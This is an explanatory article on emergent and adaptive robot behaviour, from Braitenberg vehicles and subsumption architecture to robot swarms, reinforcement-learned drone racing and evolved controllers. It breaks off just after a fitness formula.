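# Emergent behaviour as a design goal: robots and AI systems that adapt and learn from their mistakes

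## What makes a robot's behaviour emergent or adaptive?

In robotics, behaviour is emergent when no rule or instruction in the machine describes it and it arises from the interaction of the machine's parts, its body and its surroundings. Behaviour is adaptive when it changes in response to experience, so that the machine keeps or improves its performance. A typical factory arm shows neither, because it repeats a path that an engineer has specified point by point. Engineers who build robots for homes or open ground cannot specify everything in advance, so some of them set a few simple rules, or a score and a procedure that searches for rules that score well, and let the behaviour emerge from those.

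All these machines run the same loop. A program called the controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. The motors move the body, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes small wheeled robots, one of which completes the loop in a tenth of a second. A slightly different reading can produce a markedly different command, and each command alters the readings that follow. Nolfi therefore treats behaviour as a property of the whole loop, and argues that even someone with complete knowledge of the controller, the body and the room can hardly predict what the robot will do.

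### A cart with two sensors and two wheels

The standard small example comes from *Vehicles*, Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book of thought experiments. A cart has two wheels, each with its own motor, and a light sensor on each side at the front. Each sensor is wired to one motor, which turns faster when the sensor detects more light. The wires can connect each sensor to the motor on the same side or the opposite side.

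Takahashi and El Hady (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior*, write both versions as one rule. With s_L and s_R for the sensor readings and v_L and v_R for the wheel speeds:

v_L = v₀ + g[(1 − a)s_L + a·s_R]

v_R = v₀ + g[(1 − a)s_R + a·s_L]

Here v₀ is the cart's speed in the dark, g is how strongly light drives the wheels, and a is the share of the signal that crosses over. The cart steers away from a light when a is below ½ and toward it when a is above ½. Suppose v₀ is 2 cm per second, g is 1, the wheels are 10 cm apart, and a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The sensor readings below are invented, but the wheel speeds follow from the rule. The rate of turn is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels.

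| Wiring | Moment | Left sensor | Right sensor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed (a = 1) | Start | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Turns left, toward the lamp, at about 11° a second |
| Crossed (a = 1) | Some seconds later | 9 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11 | Almost faces the lamp and drives faster |
| Uncrossed (a = 0) | Start | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | Turns right, away from the lamp, at about 11° a second |
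| Uncrossed (a = 0) | Some seconds later | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Still turns away, and has slowed down |

Neither cart contains anything about lamps, directions or destinations, yet an onlooker would say that the crossed cart attacks the lamp and the uncrossed cart flees from it. A simulation by Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, makes this gap between wiring and behaviour measurable. They built a crossed cart on active inference, a theory in which perception and movement both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensor readings. The only expectation they gave the controller was that each wheel's speed should match the light at the opposite sensor. In the run they plotted, the mismatch reached its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, while the cart took about two seconds to reach the light. With different weights in the same equations,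 the cart hardly moved.

### What counts as emergent

The cart's approach to the lamp counts as emergent under some definitions but not others, even though it looks like a clear case.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gave philosophers an influential definition of emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through what every part does at every step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads so irregularly that nobody could tell from the rule whether it would grow for ever. Simulation showed that it settles down after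 1,103 steps. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau gives the example of a circle, whose shape is not weakly emergent. No single point is round, but anyone who knows that all the points lie equally far from a centre can infer the circle without simulation. He also insists that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

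By this standard the cart's turn toward the lamp is not emergent, because there is a short cut. Rañó, in *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, derived it. For a cart turning on the spot,

rate of turn = ± (δ/d) · F′ · |∇S| · sin(θ₀ − θ)

where θ is the cart's heading, θ₀ the direction in which the light grows fastest, |∇S| how quickly it grows, δ the distance between the sensors, d the distance between the wheels, and F′ how steeply wheel speed rises with light. Crossed wires take the plus sign. The heading then swings round to θ₀ and stays there. Uncrossed wires take the minus sign, and the heading settles in the opposite direction. One line of algebra replaces the simulation.

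The carts' behaviour over a longer run is less obvious. Rañó considered carts whose wheels stop in the dark, placed in a lit area whose light fades to nothing at the edge. The uncrossed cart ends up at the edge and stays there. Most people would describe the crossed cart as seeking the light, but it wanders about the lit area indefinitely because every resting position at the edge is unstable. In simulations it bounced off the dark edge rather like a billiard ball. Rañó could prove that the cart wanders in this setting, but for surroundings with several sources of different kinds he expected equations that probably nobody can analyse, which leaves numerical methods. Which lamp the cart will hit there, and after what detours, is weakly emergent as far as anyone can tell, though failing to find a short cut does not prove that none exists. The wires are the same in each case, but Bedau accepts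 that a property can be weakly emergent under one set of conditions and not under another.

Behaviour that can be predicted only by simulation may still be regular. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell survives only with exactly three living neighbours. Starting patterns quickly collapse into a few still or blinking fragments. The only way to find out which fragments will remain is to run the simulation, and Bedau knows of the collapse itself from trying many patterns, not from a proof. An engineer who has tested a robot in two hundred rooms has the same kind of knowledge. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that being underivable except by simulation is too weak a condition, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list captures them. This added condition makes sense for robots,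 because the random jerking of a faulty motor has no short cut to predicting it either, and nobody would call it a new behaviour.

Another definition puts the observer at the centre. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, modelled theirs on Turing's test for intelligence, and it has three conditions:

- Design: someone has built the system by describing local interactions in one language, say that of wires and wheel speeds.
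- Observation: an observer who knows the design in full describes what the running system does in another language, say that of approach and flight.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Ronald and colleagues tried their test on published cases. Langton's ant, a simulated creature, passes. It follows two trivial rules for turning on and repainting black and white squares, yet after thousands of moves it starts to build an endless straight "highway". A wall-following robot by Luc Steels fails. Steels had called its behaviour emergent because neither of its two layers of control, one for avoiding obstacles and one for seeking walls, specifies a fixed distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows about the two layers can work out the result. The crossed cart's turn toward the lamp also fails,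 since any surprise it causes a newcomer ends once they have read the table above. Its endless wandering in the light will probably surprise people for longer.

The test's weakness is that surprise wears off. Ronald and colleagues concede that simulated flocks of birds were a clear case of emergence in 1987 and arguably stopped being one once computer animators used the technique every day. The birds' rules had not changed. Bedau leaves the surprise view out of his classification because it makes emergence subjective, and the test does seem to fail on this point as an account of what emergence is. Ronald and colleagues partly answer the objection by asking how hard an observer must work to connect the two descriptions, which is a better question than whether the observer was surprised. They also suggest that experimenters could write down their expectations beforehand. Read this way, the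 test measures how well experimenters understand their machine.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) use two stories to show why surprise matters to engineers. In the first, a company orders a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. The engineer lays out the lines from known geometry, and the cart does what the layout implies. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise", which classical engineering demands. In the second, the company orders a robot to clear litter at night, and the engineer evolves its controller by keeping the variants that collect more. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the litter it finds. The customer is delighted, but the engineer cannot fully explain why the robot works, and if the office changes, he can only evolve the controller again. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer does not understand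 the result but it stays within the bounds he expected. They reserve "surprising surprise" for results that astonish everyone.

Ronald and Sipper also distinguish problems during development from problems in use. An evolved program that packs pallets may take an unpredictable time to find an arrangement, but anyone can inspect the arrangement before using it. A program that distributes work among web servers may run well for months, then degrade badly under heavy load while customers are using it. Because no theory establishes the limits within which an emergent design is reliable, they want much stricter testing for such products than for conventional ones. The paper's stories are invented and its 72 per cent figure is not a measurement, so it offers a way to classify risks but no evidence of their size.

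Robot builders also use a plainer criterion, given by Hutt, Warwick and Goodhew (2007) in *Emergent Behaviours In Autonomous Robots*: a behaviour is emergent when the simple system that generates it contains no explicit description of it. Steels's reasoning about the wall-follower was similar. By this criterion, the cart's approach to the lamp is emergent regardless of who watches or whether Rañó has a formula for it. The criterion is broad and includes many simple machines, but a builder can apply it by reading the program, and it matches the ordinary use of "emergent" for robots, from layered controllers to swarms. Bedau's question (could a formula replace the trials?) and the question of surprise (do the builders understand the result?) can then help builders sort emergent behaviours by how much testing they need.

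### Emergent is not the same as adaptive

A machine can have emergent behaviour without adapting. Nolfi's clearest example is the passive walker that Tad McGeer developed in simulation in 1990. It is a pair of legs with knees and a hip that walks down a four-degree slope without motors or a controller. Gravity and the impact of the feet on the ground produce the gait because McGeer chose the leg length, leg mass and foot size carefully. Nothing in the walker can change with experience. Braitenberg's cart cannot change either, and its wiring stays the same however many lamps it encounters.

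Behaviour can also be adaptive without being emergent. Suppose the mail cart's left motor wears and the cart begins to drift, but the programmer has foreseen this and written a line of code that measures the drift after every ten metres and raises the slower wheel's setting by one per cent. The cart adapts, because it performs better as a result of what has happened to it. The adaptation is not emergent, because the program explicitly specifies it.

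The word "adaptive" has a second meaning that causes confusion. Baltieri and Buckley, like many researchers who work partly in biology, use it for behaviour that suits an agent's surroundings, even if nothing in the agent changes during its life. Evolution adapts a beetle to its habitat in this sense. For a machine that people buy and use, the useful meaning is change through the machine's own experience.

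Change by itself is not enough either. Takahashi and El Hady simulated a Braitenberg vehicle that gets a new wiring, drawn at random, each time it touches a wall. How much of its time it spends in a given wiring depends on how often that wiring comes up and on how long it lasts before the next contact:

share of time = frequency × average duration ÷ average time between contacts

The simulated vehicle matched this formula to within about a tenth of a percentage point. If two wirings come up equally often, but one keeps the cart off the walls for nine seconds on average and the other for one, the cart will spend 90 per cent of its time in the first wiring. Each draw is still as random as the first, but a visitor would conclude that the cart had learned to avoid walls. Evidence of adaptation therefore has to show that the machine has improved because of its experience, which a record of what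 it does most of the time cannot do.

### The vocabulary of learned behaviour

In another simulation by Takahashi and El Hady, a particle in a box either circles or drifts straight across, and the run ends when it touches the wall. They rewarded the particle for reaching the wall and added a rule that it keeps its current way of moving after a rewarded run and otherwise draws a new one. With this rule, drifting came up more often. But circling lasted so much longer that the response to reward had to be strong before drifting filled even half of the record.

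This is nearly the smallest possible case of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The robot learns a controller, called a policy, that maps what it observes to what it does. In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network, which is a very long formula. Training adjusts the numbers in this formula, called parameters, which can run into the billions.

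Rewards often come late, so the learning procedure has to work out which of many movements contributed to them. Suppose the cart receives a reward of 1 if it touches the lamp within a minute and 0 otherwise. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, which here is the chance of success. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. If the cart swings left and the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the swing has an advantage of +0.15, and training makes a left swing more likely in that situation. A right swing that lowered the estimate to 0.50 would have an advantage of −0.10 and become less likely.

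Trial and error takes time and breaks hardware, so much of it is done in simulation. A simulation is a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, and thousands of copies of the robot can train in it at once. A policy trained only in simulation tends to do worse on the physical robot, a loss known as the reality gap. Imitation avoids much of the trial and error. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot, and this is recorded as a demonstration. A training program then uses many demonstrations to adjust the policy until the robot's movements resemble the person's.

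Large policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. Its developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations. If its parameters no longer change in use, it is a frozen policy. The "emergent abilities" that people claim for large models are skills that appear without specific training for them, and whether they exist is disputed.

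### Four ways past the instructions

Two of Nolfi's robots show how much a frozen policy can do. The first had eight infrared sensors and had to find a cylinder in a small walled arena and stay near it. Nolfi evolved its controller by varying the parameters at random and keeping the variants that spent more time by the cylinder. Walls and cylinders give largely overlapping sensor readings, so a single reading rarely tells them apart, but the evolved controllers did the task without classifying objects. Roughly, they turned left when something was on the right, turned right when something was on the left, backed off when something was in front, and otherwise drove on. Beside a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers another left turn, and the robot leaves. Beside a cylinder, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers a right turn, then a left again, so the robot stays, rocking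 back and forth. Nolfi warns that with slightly sharper or weaker turns, small differences add up and the rocking may never start.

The other robot drove laps of a small maze in which a black disk appeared for a limited time, and on later laps it had to signal whenever it passed the place where the disk had been. Two neurons in its network changed slowly in response to its sensor readings, and their state came to track the robot's position in the maze. The network's internal state changed with the robot's recent history, while its parameters, which evolution had set, stayed fixed.

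| How the machine goes beyond its instructions | What the maker sets | What changes in use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with an unforeseen result | The rules | Nothing in the controller | The crossed-wire cart, which wanders for ever in the light, as Rañó showed |
| A policy trained and then frozen | A reward, or a set of demonstrations | Nothing in the controller | The cylinder-finding robot that Nolfi evolved |
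| A frozen policy that adjusts within a run | A reward or demonstrations, and a network that keeps a trace of recent history | The trace, until someone resets it | The maze robot that Nolfi describes |
| A policy whose parameters change after deployment | A starting policy and a rule for updating it | The parameters themselves | A cart in a customer's building that keeps a wiring that reached the lamp and replaces one that did not |

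The maze robot and the self-updating cart are hard to tell apart by watching them, since both do better after some experience. The difference appears after a restart, which erases the maze robot's trace and returns it to exactly the state its maker tested. The cart restarts with the wiring it last kept, which its maker may never have tested.

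## Why do researchers want behaviour that nobody wrote?

Emergent behaviour is harder to predict, but it can help a robot cope in a home or an office, where nobody can list in advance everything it will meet. It also suits tasks where people can say what counts as success much more easily than how to achieve it. A robot that changes its own behaviour may keep working after damage, and a group of robots without a leader can lose members and carry on.

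### Surroundings that nobody can list

Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI in California built in the late 1960s, is an example of the alternative to emergent behaviour. Its computer turned camera pictures into a symbolic description of the room, planned a series of actions from it, and carried them out. This worked in rooms that SRI had prepared. They were evenly lit and bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, and dark baseboards marked where the walls met the floor. In an ordinary office, people walk about, chairs move, and a sensor may return a reading that matches nothing in the room.

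Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided his program by behaviour. In a program built like Shakey's, sensing, modelling, planning and acting form a chain, and the robot cannot move until every stage exists. Brooks instead listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7). The builder makes a complete controller for level 0, debugs it and never alters it again. The next layer can read signals inside level 0 and replace some of them. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because the higher layers take over, or subsume, the roles of the lower ones.

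Each layer consists of small programs called modules, which all run at the same time and send short messages along fixed connections. They share no memory, and no central module controls the rest. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by blocking a module's output for a set time (inhibition) or by temporarily replacing a module's usual input with another message (suppression). If the higher layer sends nothing more, the block expires and the lower layer controls the robot again.

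Level 0 kept the robot away from obstacles. Twelve sonar sensors around its body gave a rough map of what was nearby. One module treated each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, and added up the forces. Each force fell with the square of the distance, so a chair half a metre away pushed four times as hard as one a metre away. When the total became large enough, another module sent a command to turn and drive off. A separate module stopped the robot if anything lay directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot moved into a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives, although no module contained instructions for being herded.

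Level 1 made the robot wander. One module chose a new heading about every ten seconds. Another treated this heading as a pull, combined it with the pushes that level 0 had already calculated, and sent the result to the wheels in place of level 0's command to flee. The robot now roamed without hitting things, and level 1 needed very little code because level 0 still did most of the computation.

Level 2 gave the robot destinations. When the robot had stood idle for a few seconds, a module inhibited the wandering and started searching for a corridor of free space. Another module then sent headings toward the far end of the corridor, and the lower layers steered the robot around people and furniture. Brooks wanted to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but that module was unfinished, so he used sonar. Levels 3 to 7 were planned but not yet built.

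An example from the trials shows what Brooks hoped to gain. A bad sonar reading sometimes placed the goal behind a wall. The robot drove toward it and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost cancelled out. No module could detect that the goal was unreachable, but standing still for a few seconds triggered a new search for a corridor, so the robot soon set off somewhere else. A rule that Brooks had written to start the robot's explorations also let it recover from a sensor error.

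In the trials, the robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though Brooks admits that the people who served as moving obstacles were careful to move slowly. The trials show that the layers can work together in a cluttered room, which Shakey's method had not managed, but they give little evidence of how often such a robot would fail over a year.

### Following a wall without a rule for it

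Maja Mataric built a later robot called Toto in Brooks's laboratory. Mataric, in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, describes its lowest layer as a collection of reflex-like rules that result in "emergent boundary-tracing". Three invented rules show how this can happen:

- If anything is closer than 40 cm, turn away from it.
- If the nearest object is behind your right shoulder, turn slightly right.
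- Otherwise, drive straight on.

A robot with these rules will follow a wall on its right. If it is heading slightly toward the wall, it soon comes within 40 cm and turns away. It is then heading slightly away from the wall, which puts the nearest point of the wall behind its right shoulder, so it turns back. These two corrections alternate, and the robot travels along the wall. When it passes an outside corner, the corner falls behind its shoulder and the robot turns around it. None of the rules is specific to walls, so the same robot would also follow the outline of a sofa.

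Robots with rules of this kind can also surprise the people who wrote the rules. UC Davis' *Robots That Act Like Rats* describes robots ringed with touch sensors, which researchers had programmed to stay in contact with whatever they touched, as rats do. In a rectangular arena, the robots scuttled along the walls and bumped repeatedly into a corner, but they favoured one wall and kept circling the arena instead of settling in the corner. The wall-following was not very surprising given their programming, but the preference for one wall was. When the researchers went back to their recordings of real rats, they found the same preference, which they had overlooked.

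### Does this scale up to tasks that need thought?

Brooks believed that layers of this kind could eventually account for nearly all intelligent behaviour. In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) asks whether 97 per cent of human activity would really be possible without concepts, ideas such as "cup" or "guest" that a mind can combine and reason with.

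Kirsh concedes that reactive control, in which current sensor readings more or less directly determine the next action, can accomplish a lot wherever the surroundings supply enough cues and a wrong move does no lasting harm. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, takes close looking but little reasoning. The player can see enough to choose the next move, and a piece that fits correctly now will never get in the way of a later one.

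Kirsh then lists five kinds of activity where the cues run out:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which means translating a general description into one's own situation;
- solving problems, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package;
- creative activity, including much of conversation.

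Making tea combines several of them. A reactive controller could pour and stir. But the number of cups depends on how many people are waiting, and how to stack the tray depends on what still has to go on it and the route to the parlour. The robot can't see any of this by looking at the cup it is filling.

He also argues, about learning, that a robot hand tuned to the red streak and shiny rim of a cola can has nothing it can reuse for a coffee cup, so the builder has to add another layer. About failure, he argues that when a radio repairer's usual fixes don't work, the repairer reasons about the cause, while a layered robot has only a few simpler behaviours to fall back on. Brooks's robot escaped from the wall because any other goal would do just as well. A robot that had to deliver something to the room behind that wall would have gained nothing by picking a different corridor.

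Brooks supported his side of the dispute largely with robots. One of them, Herbert, looked for drink cans in offices, picked them up and brought them back. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent each other no messages. The arm began to reach when the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The arm therefore withdrew even if a person had put the can into the hand, just as it did when the robot had found the can itself. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, but it completed the whole task, from search to return, only once, in a final demonstration.

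Toto is a better answer to Kirsh, because it could travel to places that it could not sense. A layer above the wall-following rules detected landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark got its own small module, linked to the modules for neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer activated the module for that place. The activation spread along the links until it reached the module for the robot's current position, where it indicated the direction of the shortest route. This network is a map and a plan, but no central program reads it. Brooks said that he had never opposed all internal representation, only the kind that a central reasoner stores as symbols and manipulates. He also said that nobody could yet answer the empirical question of whether his approach, or the symbolic one, would scale up to thought.

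Toto weakens Kirsh's point about events out of sight, but it doesn't address his examples of the tea tray, the recipe and the broken radio. None of Brooks's robots attempted anything like them. Kirsh's list still describes well what a purely reactive controller lacks.

### What the body and the floor can do

Brooks started from the idea that complex behaviour may reflect complex surroundings rather than a complex controller. In *New Robotics*, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005) extended this idea to the robot's body. They set out thirteen design principles, five about the design process and eight about the robot itself.

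Pfeifer and colleagues' principle of "cheap design" is that a robot should exploit the physics of its surroundings. Wheels are a cheap design for an office because office floors are flat. Their principle of "ecological balance" is that a robot's tasks should be divided among its body shape, materials and controller, and that a well-suited body allows a much simpler controller. McGeer's motorless walker, which gets its gait from the slope and its own proportions, is an extreme case. A more typical one is a leg with springy muscles, which determine many details of how the joints move so that the controller does not have to specify them. Walking insects coordinate their legs partly in the same way. When one leg lifts, the load on the others changes at once, and each can respond without a signal from the first. Pfeifer and colleagues call this "morphological computation", because the body does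 part of what would otherwise have to be calculated.

Pfeifer and colleagues also advise engineers to design for emergence, which they treat as a matter of degree. The further the designer's decisions are from the final behaviour, the more emergent the behaviour is. If an engineer specifies every joint angle, nothing is left to emerge. If the engineer specifies the stiffness of the springs instead, the joint angles emerge, and much more emerges if the engineer specifies only how the robot grows or learns. They say that systems designed in this way tend to be more adaptive and robust, but they offer this as a lesson from experience in their own and other laboratories, and describe the design of such robots as still largely an art. Some of their advice, such as the principle of redundancy, is good with or without emergence. A robot with a camera can't get about in the dark if its only backup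 is more cameras, but it can if it also has a sense of touch.

### A group without a leader

If one computer directs a hundred robots, its failure stops all of them. A swarm is a group of robots that each follow their own local rules, with no central controller, so the rest can keep working if a few fail.

*From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, 1994) describes an experiment with up to five small wheeled robots and 81 pucks spread evenly over a square arena. Each robot pushed pucks with a scoop on its front, and a switch closed when the scoop met the resistance of about three or more pucks. The robots drove straight ahead and turned away at random from walls and from each other. When the switch closed, a robot backed off, left its pucks behind and drove away in a new random direction. The robots had no map, could not communicate and could not detect a heap from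 a distance, yet they gathered the pucks into a single heap.

The rule about backing off explains the result. When a robot pushing one or two pucks runs into a heap, the switch closes and the robot backs off, leaving its pucks there. A heap loses pucks only if a robot clips its edge and carries off one or two, too few to close the switch. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a robot clips a heap if it hits within 5 cm of either edge and otherwise hits it squarely. A heap 20 cm wide then has 10 cm where robots take pucks and 10 cm where they leave them. A heap 60 cm wide has the same 10 cm for taking, but 50 cm for leaving. The large heap is therefore five times as likely as the small one to gain pucks, but no more likely to lose them. Because the number of pucks is fixed, the large heap grows at the expense of the small ones. Once only one heap is left, stray pucks have no other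 heap to join.

The robots coordinate through the pucks. When one robot changes the arena, it alters what the next robot does there, a mechanism that biologists who study termites call stigmergy. If a robot breaks down, the others continue with the same rules. Adding robots does not always help, though. Groups of three worked more efficiently than larger ones, whose members spent more time avoiding each other.

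Robots can also coordinate through physical forces, as in an experiment by Baldassarre and colleagues that Nolfi analyses. Each robot gripped its neighbour, and a sensor between its base and its upper part measured the strength and direction of the others' pull. The researchers evolved a controller for robots linked in a line, and rewarded them for moving together and approaching a light. They then linked eight robots in a ring, gave them the same controller and put them in a maze. The ring steered around obstacles, changed shape to squeeze through narrow gaps, and explored until it reached the light.

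Nobody had rewarded the robots for exploring or squeezing. One evolved rule, roughly "turn in the direction of the pull", had been useful because it aligned the robots with each other. When a robot in the maze ran into a wall, the collision also produced a pull, so the same rule turned the robot away from the wall, and its neighbours followed. Nolfi thinks such by-products have a fair chance of being useful because they grow out of behaviours that are already useful, but he points out that this isn't guaranteed.

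*Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) describes the best-known large swarm, which formed shapes specified in advance. It used 1,024 Kilobots, robots about 3 cm across that move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages with close neighbours. Four robots in fixed positions marked the origin of a coordinate system. The others started from the edge of the group and moved around it. Each calculated its position from its distances to neighbours whose positions were already established, and stopped once it was inside the required shape and could go no further. The swarm took about twelve hours to form a star or a letter K.

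No robot directed the movement, and the method allowed for robots that stalled or blocked the way. But every Kilobot stored a picture of the finished shape, so by the robot builders' criterion the star was not emergent, whereas the heap of pucks was. Having no leader and being emergent are separate properties, and the lack of a leader is what protects a swarm against the loss of a member. The Kilobots had only part of that protection, because their whole coordinate system depended on the four robots at the origin.

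### From the wanted result back to the rules

The picture in memory also made the Kilobots much easier to program. Once a robot has its coordinates, it can check whether it is inside the star, and a goal that each robot can check alone is easy to turn into a rule for each robot. "Gather everything into one heap" is harder to turn into a rule, because a robot beside one heap cannot detect whether there is another across the arena.

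There is no general method for deriving the rules for goals like this. A designer can always run a set of rules and see what the group does, but the result gives little indication of which rules would have produced something else. If the switch on the puck robots closed at one puck, they would back away from every puck they touched and move nothing, and if it closed at twenty, they would plough through small heaps and scatter them. But the goal of a single heap gives a designer no reason to choose three. Nolfi considers it "extremely hard if not completely hopeless" for a designer to work back from a wanted behaviour to the details of robot and controller, and prefers to leave the search to artificial evolution, which only needs to try out rules and score the result.

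Another way around the problem is to borrow rules from a system that already works. Devlin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Material-like robotic collectives with spatiotemporal control of strength and shape*, took theirs from embryos, whose tissues can flow like a liquid while they take shape and then stiffen. Biologists had already found that the cells do this by pushing past each other, sharing a sense of direction and sticking together. The team built about twenty disc-shaped robots with motorised gears around the rim for pushing, light sensors for direction and magnets for sticking. The group could flow into a new shape and then become rigid enough to bear a load. The group's stiffness came from pushes between neighbours, but the experimenters set every robot's direction with polarised light. The result is impressive as a material but limited as an answer to the design problem, because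 it depends on finding a natural system that already solves the same problem, and because the plan still came from an outside signal.

### A goal that is easier to state than a method

The goal in drone racing is to fly through all the gates in the right order in as little time as possible. This is easy to write down, but a method for doing it is much harder. The fastest line depends on how the drone's motors, battery and airframe behave close to their limits, and a small error at one gate affects the approach to the next.

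Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a drone called Swift for this task. Its policy learned in simulation, where the team rewarded it for progress toward the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised it for crashing. The team did not give it a racing line to follow. To narrow the reality gap, they recorded flights of the real drone and used them to correct the simulation.

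Swift then raced three human champions on an indoor course with seven gates, and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest lap was about half a second quicker than the best human lap. Of the ten races it lost, four ended when it collided with the opponent and four when it hit a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The pilots had a week to practise on the course, while Swift had trained specifically for it. Human pilots can often fly on after a collision, but nobody had trained Swift to do that. The experiment shows that a system practising toward a stated goal can find a better way around one course than champions do. It does not show whether the same would hold on other courses or in different light.

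*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control to find out whether reinforcement learning did well because it is better at finding solutions or because of what it was asked to find. In optimal control, the standard approach, engineers write a mathematical model of the drone, and a computer uses it to calculate the best commands. This approach usually splits a race into two problems, with a planner calculating the fastest path through the gates and a controller keeping the drone on that path. The learned policy was faster and more reliable than optimal control, and reached 108 km an hour and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity.

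Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning won because it had a better objective, not because it was better at optimising a given one. Suppose the drone drifts 40 cm off its path but still has plenty of room to pass through the gate. The controller that follows the path treats the 40 cm as an error and uses thrust to correct it. But the fastest path leaves the motors hardly any thrust to spare, and after the drift, the old path is no longer the fastest way to the gate. The learned policy has no set path and is rewarded for progress through the gates, so it heads for the next gate from wherever it is. It also trained in simulations with randomly varied physics, which prepared it for a real drone that does not quite match the model.

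This explanation implies that reinforcement learning helps only where the path is a means to an end and people can state that end correctly as a score. If the path itself matters, as it does for a robot that lays a weld, following it closely is the real objective and reinforcement learning loses its advantage.

Autonomous racing has since moved out of the laboratories that organised the early contests. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, won a competition for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi. It then beat human pilots, including three former world champions of the Drone Champions League, in a knockout tournament. The result is stronger evidence than Swift's races in one respect, because the team did not control the course or the rules. But a knockout tournament has very few races, so it cannot show who would win a long series.

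### The case for writing it down

A planned path slows a racing drone, but an engineer can draw it before take-off, measure its distance from every pillar, and reject it if it passes too close to one. She can double the required distance by changing one number. If the drone crashes, she can find out whether the map was wrong, the path was bad or the controller failed to follow it. She can do none of this directly with the parameters of a learned policy, and changing the required distance may mean training the policy again. It is also easier to prove that a controller is safe when its model and limits are written out. For a robot that works beside people, or one that repeats the same movement for ten years, these advantages can easily outweigh a gain of half a second a lap.

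Brooks's layers had a related problem. Suppression always lets the higher layer overrule the lower one, but builders found that the lower layer should sometimes take priority. During the 1990s, several groups kept fast reactive behaviours at the bottom but added explicit planning on top. In one common three-layer design, the bottom layer is a set of reactive skills, the middle layer switches them on and off in the order a task requires, and the top layer reasons about goals, time and resources. This design could meet Kirsh's objection about tea by using a skill to pour and the planner to count the cups.

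Swift also combines learned and conventional parts. A conventional program estimates where the drone is by combining data from its motion sensors with the gates that a neural network finds in the camera image. The learned policy uses this estimate to choose the total thrust and how fast the drone should turn, and a conventional controller converts these choices into motor speeds. Reinforcement learning supplied only the part that engineers found hardest to write, which was how to fly the course. In the Delft drone, the network also replaces the conventional controller and sends commands directly to the motors.

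## How can evolution or practice in simulation design a robot's behaviour?

Artificial evolution and reinforcement learning both search for controllers that score well. Evolution gives each controller one score for a whole run and uses it to decide which controllers to keep, while reinforcement learning uses the rewards within a run to adjust the parameters of a policy. Both need thousands to hundreds of millions of attempts, most of them in simulation. A controller can score well there because of the simulator's errors as easily as because of its accurate physics.

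### Breeding a controller

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran one of the first such experiments entirely on a physical robot. They used a Khepera, a small round robot with two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other, and put it in a maze that formed a closed loop. A neural network connected the sensors to the wheels, and evolution had to find the strengths of its connections. Floreano and Keller, in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe the procedure:

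1. A program writes 80 random strings of bits, called genomes. Each genome sets the connection strengths of one network.
2. The robot drives with each network in turn, and the program calculates a score for the run, called its fitness.
3. The program selects the genomes with the highest fitness as parents.
4. It pairs the parents, combines parts of their strings, and changes a few bits at random (mutation).
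5. The new genomes form the next generation, and the program returns to step 2.

None of these steps uses any information about why a controller scored well. Everything the engineer wants therefore has to be in the fitness formula, which in this experiment multiplied three terms:

fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

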